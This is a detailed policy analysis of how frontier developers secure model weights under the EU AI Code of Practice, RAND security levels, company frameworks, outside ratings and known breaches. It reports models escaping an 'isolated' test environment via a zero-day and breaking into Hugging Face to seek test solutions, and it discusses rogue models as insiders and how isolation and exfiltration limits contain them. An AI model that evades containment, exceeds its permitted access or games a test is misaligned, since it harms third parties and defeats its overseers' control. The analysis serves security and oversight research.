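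The measure does not specify how capable these attackers are. Non-state outsiders include both amateurs and criminal syndicates, and insiders include both temporary workers with no access to the weights and senior engineers who can copy them. A developer could write a goal that mentions all the required groups but covers only the weaker members of each.

Commitment 6, however, limits which goal the developer can choose. Security must be strong enough to keep the systemic risks from theft acceptable, and the developer has to justify its judgement of what is acceptable. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case it has underestimated what the model can do or its defences fail. The Commission could therefore reject a goal of stopping only amateurs if the model helps people make biological weapons. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and any dispute would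 start from those criteria.

OpenAI's public policy lists its security controls but doesn't identify the attackers it expects them to stop, so OpenAI must identify them to the European regulator in its Security Goal. Until April 2026, Google recommended SL2 for several dangerous capabilities. SL2 would have been incomplete as a Security Goal because it leaves out insiders. Google's newer SL2+ covers both groups of attackers that the Code requires, and the Code may have influenced the change.

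Anthropic's case is harder to judge. When it activated its ASL-3 standard, it excluded from the standard's scope insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Under the Code's wording, Anthropic could argue that covering its other insiders satisfies the requirement. But the Code calls for its measures to be interpreted in light of their purpose, and a Security Goal that left out the people with access would be difficult to defend.

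The developer must explain all this in a Model Report before it puts the model on the market. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe the Security Goal, the security measures in place, how these meet the goal, and how far they align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". This example is the only remaining reference to RAND in the Code's security provisions. A developer could comply with security below SL3 if it disclosed this and made a good case that SL3 was unnecessary.

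The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and EU confidentiality rules apply to it. The AI Office can learn in detail which attackers a company expects to stop, but customers, rivals and researchers might not. Companies can reasonably keep many of the controls secret, but they could publish the Security Goal itself with little harm.

The EU requires adequate security from every developer it covers and checks it mostly in private, whereas California relies mainly on public disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. Anyone can compare what the developers publish, and the state can fine a developer that fails to follow its own framework.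 But the law sets no security level and does not require the practices to be adequate, so a developer can comply with weak security if its framework promises nothing stronger.

### Appendix 4 and RAND's lists

Appendix 4 of the Code sets out the controls in five groups. Each control serves an objective, such as preventing unauthorised access to weights in storage. The levels in the table are approximate, because the Appendix is much less detailed than RAND's lists.

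| Group | Main controls | Comparison with RAND |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Multifactor login, email filtering, rules for portable drives, regular software updates | Mostly SL1 and SL2, without RAND's deadlines |
| Stored and running weights | A register of all copies, encryption, alerts, restricted data centres, confidential computing "as appropriate" | Mostly SL2 and SL3, but confidential computing starts at SL4 |
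| Interfaces to the weights | Authorised people and software only, security reviews, output limits, few people with direct access | Resembles SL3, without its caps on numbers or its second approver |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolation of models, checks on training data | Part of SL3, plus protection against sabotage, which RAND's levels do not cover |
| Assurance | Security reviews, test attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, integrity tests of staff, constant monitoring | Looser on outside testing than SL2, but integrity tests start at SL4 |

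The general measures are ones you would expect any competent technology company to take, such as keeping guest Wi-Fi separate from the work network and checking the identity of devices before they connect. They are weak on timing, because the Code requires only "regular" updates, whereas RAND sets deadlines that tighten from SL1 to SL3. A company could update regularly and still leave a known flaw, like the one that let attackers into LastPass, open for months.

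The second group begins with a register of every device and location that holds the weights, which helps because a developer cannot guard a copy it has forgotten. RAND's SL3 goes further, allowing the weights only in a small number of centrally managed places. The Code also requires an alert when somebody copies weights to an "unmanaged" device, one that the company does not control. A company laptop is normally a managed device, so copying weights to one, which RAND forbids from SL2 upwards, might not trigger the alert.

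Developers must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, with keys that are at least 256 bits strong and stay in a tamper-resistant chip. They may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into memory that does not store them permanently. Someone who steals a drive should then get nothing useful. The Code relies on confidential computing to protect the weights while the model is running.

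Here the Code appears stricter than SL3, but it requires the technology only "as appropriate" (the third draft required it "if feasible"). A developer can argue that the technology would slow its service too much or does not yet work on its hardware, but the developer would still have to prevent unauthorised access to weights in use some other way.

The third group covers the programs through which people and software use the weights. Developers must explicitly authorise each person and program, and check the permissions at least every six months. The experts weakened one control between the third draft in March and the final Code in July. The draft gave the example of a thorough review of each interface by a security team. The final Code also accepts an automated review, if it is at least as strict as the company's best automated review of other sensitive code. This may work well, because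 AI tools have become good at finding flaws, but a company whose automated reviews are poor has only a low standard to meet.

The Code then asks developers to make theft through these interfaces harder, by methods "such as output rate limiting". It doesn't specify a rate, although a limit that delays a theft by months protects the weights far better than one that delays it by an afternoon. Developers must also limit how many people have direct access without these protections, but they can choose the number.

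The measures on insiders apply to models as well as people. To prevent a model from copying itself out or sabotaging its developer's work, they require developers to isolate models in sandboxes, which are restricted environments. The experts added models as insiders in the third draft because they were concerned about a rogue model running inside the company. This improves on RAND's scale, which has no obvious place for a model as an insider. The Code is milder than RAND's scale on human insiders. It requires background checks on people who have or might reasonably obtain access to the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 includes checks on all employees.

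The last group is meant to assure the developer that everything else works. The Code requires outside validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer judges whether it is. A large company with hundreds of security staff could conclude that it never needs an independent review. RAND lists outside penetration tests from SL2, whereas the Code requires frequent test attacks but lets the company's own staff carry them out. The Code also requires periodic integrity tests of staff, such as checking whether an employee reports an offer from a stranger. RAND lists these tests only from SL4.

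### What the list leaves out

The most important omission from Appendix 4 is probably approval by a second person, which Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND all treat as a basic protection for weights. Suppose an engineer with authorised direct access decides to sell the model. She can log in with two forms of identification, as the Code requires, and copy the weights without anyone else's approval. If she uses a server on the company's register, the alert for unmanaged devices does not go off until she moves the file further. The company then depends on its monitoring and on the background check she passed years ago.

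The Code also omits independent security layers, whereas RAND recommends two at SL3. A developer could make every control in Appendix 4 depend on a single login system, and a checklist would not reveal this weakness because each control would be present.

Appendix 4 also has no measure aimed specifically at attacks through suppliers, which are one of RAND's nine categories of attack. Frontier developers run software from hundreds of other companies and often keep their weights in other companies' data centres.

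None of this makes such gaps lawful. Developers must implement the measures needed to meet the Security Goal, "including" those in Appendix 4, so the list is not exhaustive. If the goal covers engineers with access, the AI Office could ask how the company would stop the engineer in the example, and requiring a second approver would be an obvious answer. But the AI Office would have to raise the issue and argue successfully that the measure was needed, whereas if the Code required a second approver, it would only have to check whether the company had one.

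Another part of the Code increases the number of people with access to a developer's models. Developers must give independent evaluators access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, because an evaluator can't measure a model's dangerous knowledge if the model keeps refusing to answer. A thief would also most want these versions. The Code lets developers provide access through an online interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, so evaluators need not receive the weights, but each arrangement adds another interface to secure.

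### Alternatives and staged implementation

A developer may replace any listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution in its Model Report. This helps companies in unusual circumstances. The start-up in the earlier example, which keeps its only copy of the weights in a sealed room, could explain that it has no public-facing systems and so does not need a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in them.

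This flexibility means that the AI Office has to assess each substitution. If ten developers each replace five controls, it has fifty arguments to evaluate, many of them about systems it has never seen. It also receives the Model Report only shortly before release, by which time the developer may have had weights worth stealing for months. It should receive the developer's general safety framework earlier, but that describes the security planned for each tier of risk only at a high level.

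Developers may also introduce controls in stages as a model becomes more capable. A model in its first week of training can do very little, so protecting every early copy as strictly as the finished model would waste effort. The experts made this argument in the third draft, which allowed developers to protect later saved versions before earlier ones.

Staging works only if the developer knows roughly what its model can do. OpenAI tightened its controls for GPT-6 Astra only after it had built and tested the model. To prevent this, the Code requires developers to account for expected capabilities in their security, run lighter tests throughout development, and forecast when a model will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A developer whose forecast is wrong could still follow the staging rule and protect its weights too late.

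### The exemption for models behind the best open one

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anybody can download. The reasoning, which is the same as RAND's, is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months. If a developer finishes training a leading model on 1 March and releases it on 1 May, an open-weight model would overtake it around 1 September, counting the gap from release. The developer would have to protect the finished weights under the Code for about six months, two before release and four after. A developer whose model is six months behind the leaders at release would be exempt from the first day, because an open-weight model would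 already have overtaken it.

In practice, the security commitment therefore binds only the few companies ahead of the best open-weight model, and only for their newest models. Its reach could shrink further. According to a European Union document of July 2026, the capability gap is narrowing and frontier capabilities are expected to become increasingly accessible, including to criminals. If the gap were two months, the developer in the example would be free of the commitment by 1 July.

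Much of this seemingly large loophole is unavoidable, because once a better model is public, security at other companies cannot make it private again. Good security can therefore provide a delay of roughly four months in this case.

The main difficulty is how to apply the word "inferior", since four months is an average across many abilities and a model can trail overall while leading in one. For example, a closed model might score below the best open-weight model in mathematics, writing and general coding but be better at finding flaws in industrial control systems. The Code does not specify whether such a model is exempt. Given the purpose of the commitment, it shouldn't be, because a thief would want the model for that ability.

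The experts could have based the security exemption on a better test from elsewhere in the Code, but they included none of its conditions. Under that test, developers have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the model must not score more than negligibly higher on any relevant benchmark, and must have no other known feature that would make it materially riskier. The developer must also allow a margin for measurement errors.

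The exemption removes protections against theft and also Appendix 4's measures against sabotage, such as checking training data for signs of tampering. But tampering with a model that a bank or hospital uses can still do harm, even if a better model is freely available. The AI Act itself has no equivalent exemption, so the developer would still have to protect the model adequately.

Finally, the exemption lets one company's decision lower the requirements for others. When a developer publishes the weights of a new model, Commitment 6 stops applying to every closed model that is inferior to it. How long other companies' security duties under the Code last therefore depends on the developer most willing to publish the weights of a good model.

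### Who signed

The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Arab 48. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reported that a Commission spokesman reaffirmed Anthropic's commitment to the Code in April 2026, when the company was discussing its cybersecurity models with the EU. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty.

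Although Meta refused to sign the Code, the AI Act still requires it to provide adequate security for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU. Meta can choose how to show that it has done so, and could base its case on RAND's levels or on an ordinary security certificate. Signatories, by contrast, all have to answer the same questions about attackers, controls and alternatives, which makes their answers easier to compare.

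### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, including the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

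The Commission asked about safety and security, and about copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays a report by the news site Euractiv on the security questions. The Commission asked whether developers had appropriate protection for their models and physical infrastructure, and requested evidence of measures to prevent theft by people or other AI systems. It also asked what access outside evaluators received and what the companies did with their recommendations. These questions closely follow the Code, which also covers theft by AI systems.

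Reports differ on how many companies received the security questions. Nemko Digital reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received requests on safety and about 20 received requests on copyright, as quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures fit better with a combined total of just over 30. Some frontier developers may have received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

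At first the Commission would not name the recipients. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, along with several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She also said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code, however, allows a dangerous model onto the market if the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

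Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes a request for information as a procedure that comes before any formal investigation. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and restrict a model's availability. It can also fine a company for inadequate security, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

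On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and noted that the requests did not imply any breach. To find that a company's security was inadequate, the Commission would have to decide which attackers the company should have been able to stop. The third draft of the Code had set this standard at SL3, but the final Code left it open. The Commission would have about ten developers' answers to compare, more than anyone outside the companies has had before.

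## How security differs between developers: public statements, outside assessments and breaches

The European Commission can demand that developers explain how they protect their weights. Everyone else has to rely on what the companies publish, outside assessments of it, and known breaches. The table gives the public statements of the developers with the most detailed policies, and of four that have published none. Its entries on outside checks draw partly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compared nine companies' practices as of early June 2026.

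| Developer | Attackers named | RAND level named | Claim to have reached a level or standard | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers and some insiders in the 2025 standard; no such list in the current policy | SL4, only as advice to the industry | Its own ASL-3 standard, activated in May 2025 | Auditors reviewed an early design; yearly outside review of procedures |
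| Google DeepMind | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, at SL2+ | SL2+ (Google's own addition), SL3 and SL4 | SL2, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 | None described in its framework |
| OpenAI | None | None | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no direct statement about security | Framework requires regular audits |
| Meta | None in its security measures | None in its security measures | None in its security measures | None described in its framework |
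| xAI | Sophisticated non-state attackers, insiders and state-sponsored attackers | None in its security measures | In August 2025, protection from "a motivated non-state actor" | Evaluations of its general security controls |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No published framework of their own | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework |

Most of this evidence about developers' security is weak. The best evidence would be a published report by skilled testers who had tried to steal the weights, and the next best would be an auditor's findings on whether the controls work. A company's statement that it meets a standard is weaker evidence, because the company benefits from a favourable answer, and a promise about future security is weaker still. Outsiders' estimates don't have that bias, but they rest on much the same public documents. A break-in is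 strong evidence that a defence failed, but a year without a known break-in doesn't show that the defences worked.

The details of xAI's commitments suggest that ranking companies by the attackers they name would be a mistake. xAI would come first in such a ranking, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it one of the index's three failing grades.

### What xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon promise

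In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to maintain a Security Goal that covers sophisticated non-state attackers, insiders, state-sponsored attackers and "other foreseeable actors". The term "Security Goal" comes from the EU Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI signed. The Code requires a signatory to cover states only if it expects them to attack, so xAI's promise exceeds the minimum. Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded states that target the company. Google recommends SL4, the first level meant to stop such states, only for models that can fully automate AI research.

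The controls xAI lists are much more ordinary than the goal. They include encrypting the weights, restricting access by job, and monitoring in real time for unauthorised transfers. xAI bases its standards on NIST 800-171, the American government's security rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. It also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. Both are worth having, and RAND's SL3 list also borrows from NIST's rules for contractors. But an auditor can confirm that xAI restricts access by job without finding out whether a foreign intelligence service could recruit someone with the right job. xAI also publishes no cap on how many people can copy the weights and no figure for how fast data can leave.

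A year earlier, in August 2025, xAI said its security was sufficient to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, according to AI Lab Watch. That is close to claiming SL3, at least against outsiders, in the same month that Google claimed only SL2. AI Lab Watch called the claim very implausible, because few technology companies are that secure and even Google doesn't claim to be. On the day xAI made the claim, news came out that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot Grok. The accident doesn't refute the claim, because a company may guard its weights far better than its chat logs. But xAI offered no evidence for the claim, and its new framework is easier to believe because it describes a goal rather than a result.

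The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, ties security to three classes of risk. A model is "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce that risk. For models below both of these classes, security depends on how Meta plans to release them, which is sensible because Meta gives some of its models away.

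Meta promises "heightened access controls" on the weights of high-risk models, and protections against tampering and exfiltration. For critical-risk models, the more dangerous class, it promises to prevent tampering and exfiltration only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its promise for high-risk models does not have this qualification.

Meta promises to continue developing a critical model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to the lowest class. It says the necessary security, including strict limits on access to the weights, is "functionally incompatible" with active development because a broader team has to work with the model. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether drastic cuts in access were feasible, and Meta in effect sides with those who thought they were not, at least during development. But stopping work does not protect the weights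 that already exist, and Meta commits to protecting those only as far as is "commercially practicable".

Meta's threat analysis covers both states and non-state groups, but as people who might misuse a model, so it doesn't show which thieves Meta expects to stop. The preparedness reports that Meta promises to publish with each major release may show more, as they are meant to include an overview of how it secures the weights against external and internal threats. Meta may redact details to protect trade secrets, but says it will explain its reasons where it can do so safely.

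Microsoft and Amazon develop models and also run data centres that hold other companies' weights, so a weakness at either could expose more than one developer. Both are among the twelve companies whose policies METR compared in 2025. In its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft promised to protect models it rates as high-risk against most cybercrime groups and insiders, roughly the attackers that SL3 covers. It said that security for its highest class of risk needed further work. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from the same month, relies heavily on the security of Amazon's cloud service, including hardware designed to keep the company's own administrators out of customers' data. That hardware is related to confidential computing, which RAND lists as a control from SL4 upwards, but a company needs more than that one control to reach SL4.

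Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework of their own. The Future of Life Institute notes that Mistral has signed the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which call for "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". The other three have signed a set of Chinese industry commitments, which include encryption and access controls for training and operational data. The lack of a framework matters more when a company keeps its models closed, so it matters more for Mistral, which sells closed models. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, so it has to describe a Security Goal to the AI Office for any closed model that the Code's security commitment covers, even if the public never sees that description.

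### What the outside assessments measured

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It concluded that security varies between developers and might not stop a sophisticated attacker. Some companies have publicly promised to protect their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no promises. Research also indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

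Bengio and colleagues reached these conclusions by reviewing published research and company documents. They did not inspect anyone's systems or rank the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that reviewed the text, but the writers kept full control of it. The finding that commitments differ is solid, since anyone can check it. Actual security very likely differs too, but the commitments are poor evidence of how much it differs, or even of which company is more secure. Google, for example, could be far more secure than a start-up with a stricter policy.

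The Future of Life Institute did rank the companies. It collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. No indicator covers weight security alone. The closest is "risk treatment", which combines control over access to models with measures against misuse and evidence that the safeguards work. It is one of four indicators in the safety frameworks area. The grades for that area were as follows:

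| Developer | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

OpenAI received a higher grade on frameworks than Google, although Google names RAND levels and OpenAI names no attackers. The grade also covers other matters, including who makes decisions, and the institute complained that it was unclear which body at Google could halt a release independently of its executives. A company could therefore raise its grade by clarifying who is in charge, without changing the security of its servers. It could also spend heavily on security without raising its grade. Another problem is that xAI's grade is based on an August 2025 framework, which xAI replaced four weeks after the evidence cutoff.

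The institute's comparison of audit provisions is more useful. OpenAI's framework requires outside auditors to regularly check its security controls for models with High capability. Anthropic commits to a yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every Risk Report on time without checking whether a criminal gang could steal the weights. Google's and Meta's frameworks described no audit function. On paper, OpenAI has the audit commitment most relevant to theft, although it reveals the least about which attackers it can stop.

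*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tried to make such comparisons stricter by scoring policies against fixed criteria. One criterion is whether a policy matches each risk threshold with a quantified containment threshold, which sets how well the developer must protect the model from theft. The coding company Magic's policy draws on RAND's report but scored zero on this criterion. Magic promises to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors", but it does not quantify that difficulty, and it will introduce the measures only when it sees evidence that its models are proficient at the dangerous tasks it tracks.

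The score reflects a real weakness in Magic's promise, since nobody could show that Magic had broken it. However, RAND's own definitions would fail the same test, because RAND put no percentage on "likely". A developer could pass the test by promising that an attack would have less than a 5 per cent chance of success, but outsiders could not check that either.

AI Lab Watch assessed more directly which thieves each company could stop. In August 2025, it put Google at SL2 and OpenAI slightly higher, questioned Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, and disbelieved xAI's claim. These views imply that the leading companies were at around SL3 or below.

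These estimates are one analyst's judgements from public documents, not audits, and companies keep most details of their security private. The real levels could be higher if developers have controls they don't disclose, or lower if the controls they describe have gaps.

The estimates are also more than a year old, and attackers have better tools now. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of zero-days across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working exploits for them, in some cases for less than $50 per run. RAND's weakest class of attacker has a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for 20 runs at that price. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Still, a developer that had changed nothing since August 2025 would probably rate lower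 today, because the scale is defined by what attackers can do.

### Breaches since 2023

None of the known intrusions at leading AI companies since 2023 involved a confirmed theft of weights, but each shows a route that worked against a well-funded company.

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. According to the press reports that made the breach public in July 2024, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The stolen information is closer to algorithmic insights, which RAND now rates on a separate scale, than to model weights. A developer can therefore secure its weights and still lose valuable research through internal messages. It is unclear how the intruder got in. The case would fit RAND's category of compromised credentials if the intruder used somebody's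 login, or its category of bypassing access controls if the system let them in without one.

Bengio and colleagues cite the infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as an example of a breach at a leading AI company. In the attack, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, Russian state hackers guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor login, then reached the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. This is a clear case of compromised credentials. Multifactor login is on RAND's list for SL1, and although the attackers worked for a state, an amateur could have used the same gap. Microsoft also hosted OpenAI's models at the time, so the hackers had entered a company that held some of the most valuable weights in the world, though Microsoft did not report losing any.

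In April 2026 unauthorised people reportedly gained access through a contractor to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Such access does not by itself provide a copy of the weights, and Anthropic could still cut the users off. The case seems closest to attacks through suppliers among RAND's nine categories of attack, though it would also count as compromised credentials if the users borrowed a contractor's login. Even temporary access may do harm if a model is dangerous because of its skill at hacking. The case also resembles the leaks at Meta and Mistral, which came through outsiders the companies had given access to.

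The attackers in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face were AI models. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no general internet access, but the models could install software packages through a program inside OpenAI's network that fetched them from outside. They found a zero-day (a previously unknown vulnerability) in that program, used it to move through OpenAI's research environment, and reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and more zero-days.

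Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Neither ITPro nor *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions any theft of weights. The attack combined at least two of RAND's categories, unauthorised code and compromised credentials.

The events inside OpenAI matter more for weight security than those at Hugging Face. OpenAI had called the test environment "highly isolated", but the isolation depended on one permitted connection, and a single unknown flaw in that connection was enough for the models to get past it. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3 because an attacker may know of such a flaw (a zero-day). As far as is known, the models did not try to copy their own weights. To do so, they would have had to find the files, which a developer can keep on separate machines from the test, and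 then move perhaps terabytes of data unnoticed. The incident therefore shows that a model can get past one of the barriers meant to stop it from stealing its own weights, though not that it can complete the theft.

Whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place did not stop the models before they had broken into another company. Hugging Face announced the attack the week before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, and its co-founder Clément Delangue had already suspected a frontier developer because the attacking agent was so sophisticated. Matt Suiche, a security engineer quoted by The Straits Times, said his own firm's agents had achieved similar results without the latest models. If he is right, human attackers with ordinary tools can attempt the same thing.

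A last group of cases involves distillation, which requires no break-in. A developer sends another company's model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American security agencies warned in September about six AI firms based in China. According to the agencies, the firms ran large campaigns to extract the capabilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The firms obtained answers and, through them, some of the models' abilities, but not the weights. Distillation falls in RAND's category of attacks specific to AI.

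Encrypting the weights or requiring two people to approve access does not prevent distillation, because the attacker uses the service as a customer would. A company could therefore lose much of the commercial value of its weights even if they had SL4 protection. Developers can defend against distillation by limiting use and detecting suspicious accounts. xAI addresses the threat in the security section of its framework, where it promises measures against large-scale extraction of reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers.

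### Why an absence of known thefts is weak evidence

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none of the later incidents described above is such a theft. Their statement leaves out the leaked models of Meta and Mistral, whose weights reached the public without permission, and covers only thefts that somebody noticed, confirmed and made public.

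Each of those steps can fail. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer that doesn't monitor its outgoing traffic well may never notice the theft. A developer that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year after it happened. Governments may know more than the victims do because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, AI developers lack access to classified intelligence about threats.

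Suppose, as a made-up example, that you think a developer's security is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has stolen the developer's weights by now, and if it is weak, a 40 per cent chance. If every theft became public, hearing of none should raise your confidence that the security is strong from 50 to about 61 per cent. If only one theft in five became public, your confidence should rise only to about 52 per cent, so hearing of no theft would be very weak evidence of strong security.

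The lack of any publicly known theft of a leading model is some evidence that criminals and activists have not stolen one, but very little evidence about states. A gang extorting the developer would have to reveal the theft, at least to its victim, and a gang that sold the weights widely would find it hard to keep the theft secret. An activist would probably publish the weights at once. A state or a rival company, however, would gain most by using the model secretly.

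Even for criminals, the record may reflect a lack of interest rather than good defences. A large model needs expensive hardware to run, and gangs already know how to make money from stolen customer data and ransom demands. Rivals can get part of what they want through distillation, without breaking in. If few people have seriously tried to steal weights, the defences have barely been tested, and the record could change quickly once a stolen model became worth the trouble.

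## What protection against state attackers would require

States are the thieves most likely to take weights unnoticed. Protection against them starts at SL4, where a developer must assume that the attacker has many zero-days and methods that may be years ahead of public knowledge. Extra security software helps less against such an attacker because each new program may have its own flaws. RAND therefore recommended shrinking the part of the system that must be trusted until experts can check all of it, and building the most critical parts in hardware.

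### Putting the weights behind hardware

At SL4, the developer keeps weights only in protected setups, which are physically separate from other equipment and have a few defined connections to the outside. A setup can be a single machine or a whole data centre, in which case even the developer's offices count as outside. This isolation makes it much harder for a thief who has broken into an employee's email to reach the weights through the company's network. It also rules out most ordinary cloud services, because the developer's machines need at least a room of their own, away from windows and thin walls.

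Every connection to a protected setup passes through a simple device that cannot run arbitrary programs. An ordinary server checks requests in software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that software can make the server do things it was not meant to do. RAND's alternative is a specialised chip with very few functions, such as passing a prompt in and an answer out. But a researcher who wants a new kind of measurement from the model can no longer just write a few lines of code, because the device may not support it.

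RAND applied the same principle to monitoring. The system sends its logs over a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so an intruder cannot erase the evidence. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights, including urgent fixes, wait at least 24 hours for review. Without that delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

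Researchers would probably feel the restrictions on software most. Only programs that had passed a thorough security review could run on machines with access to the weights, and RAND thought popular machine-learning platforms would likely fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code. The developer would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or write its own. The security team could also veto product decisions, even commercially important ones.

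RAND's SL4 list includes a direct test of the isolation. The developer runs software inside the protected setup that constantly tries to copy itself to a machine on the internet, while a team of people looks for routes the software would miss. If either gets data out, the isolation has failed, even if the developer has met every other requirement on the list.

### How fast the weights could leave

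At SL4, hardware also limits how fast data can leave a protected setup, for example through a cable that can't carry data any faster. An attacker who takes over every computer inside still can't raise the limit. Such limits apply to every network connection at SL4, but only to some of the ways researchers use the weights at SL3.

The figures below are illustrative, not any developer's real limits, and assume weights of 2 terabytes. The last column shows how long the transfer would take if a thief needed to move only a tenth as much data, the minimum margin RAND told developers to allow.

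| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 100 kilobytes per second | About 231 days | About 23 days |
| 5 per cent of the weights per year (about 3.2 kilobytes per second) | 20 years | 2 years |

On the fast link, an attacker could steal the weights before the security team worked out what the first alarm meant. At 100 kilobytes per second, the team would have months to notice the theft and cut the connection.

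The limit needs a margin because a thief may not have to move the full file. Research from January 2026 found that compression can greatly shorten the time it takes to steal weights, and part of a model may be dangerous without the rest. With a tenfold margin, 231 days becomes 23, which is still long enough if the monitoring works. But a state's best operations may defeat the monitoring and can continue for years. RAND's example for SL4 was therefore much stricter, at perhaps 5 per cent of the weights per year, though RAND said that setting an accurate figure would take more research.

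Such a strict limit would restrict some uses much more than others. At about six bytes per word, 3.2 kilobytes per second is roughly 500 words per second. That may be plenty for a research team that mainly reads the model's answers, but a public chatbot that sends each customer ten words per second could serve only about 50 customers at a time. The developer could add more protected setups, but a thief could then take a different part of the weights from each, so the limit would have to cover all of them together. The difference between uses may explain some of the disagreement among RAND's experts about output limits.

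### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware restrictions on memory access to protect weights while a chip is using them, when ordinary encryption no longer does. The protected part of the chip creates an encryption key that never leaves it, and the weights can be read only with that key. In a step called attestation, the developer checks signed proof of the chip's identity and the software it has started before sending any data. The chip then runs only code that the developer has audited and signed, which decrypts the weights, calculates an answer and releases only that answer. A cloud company's administrator may control the computer around the chip but should see only encrypted data.

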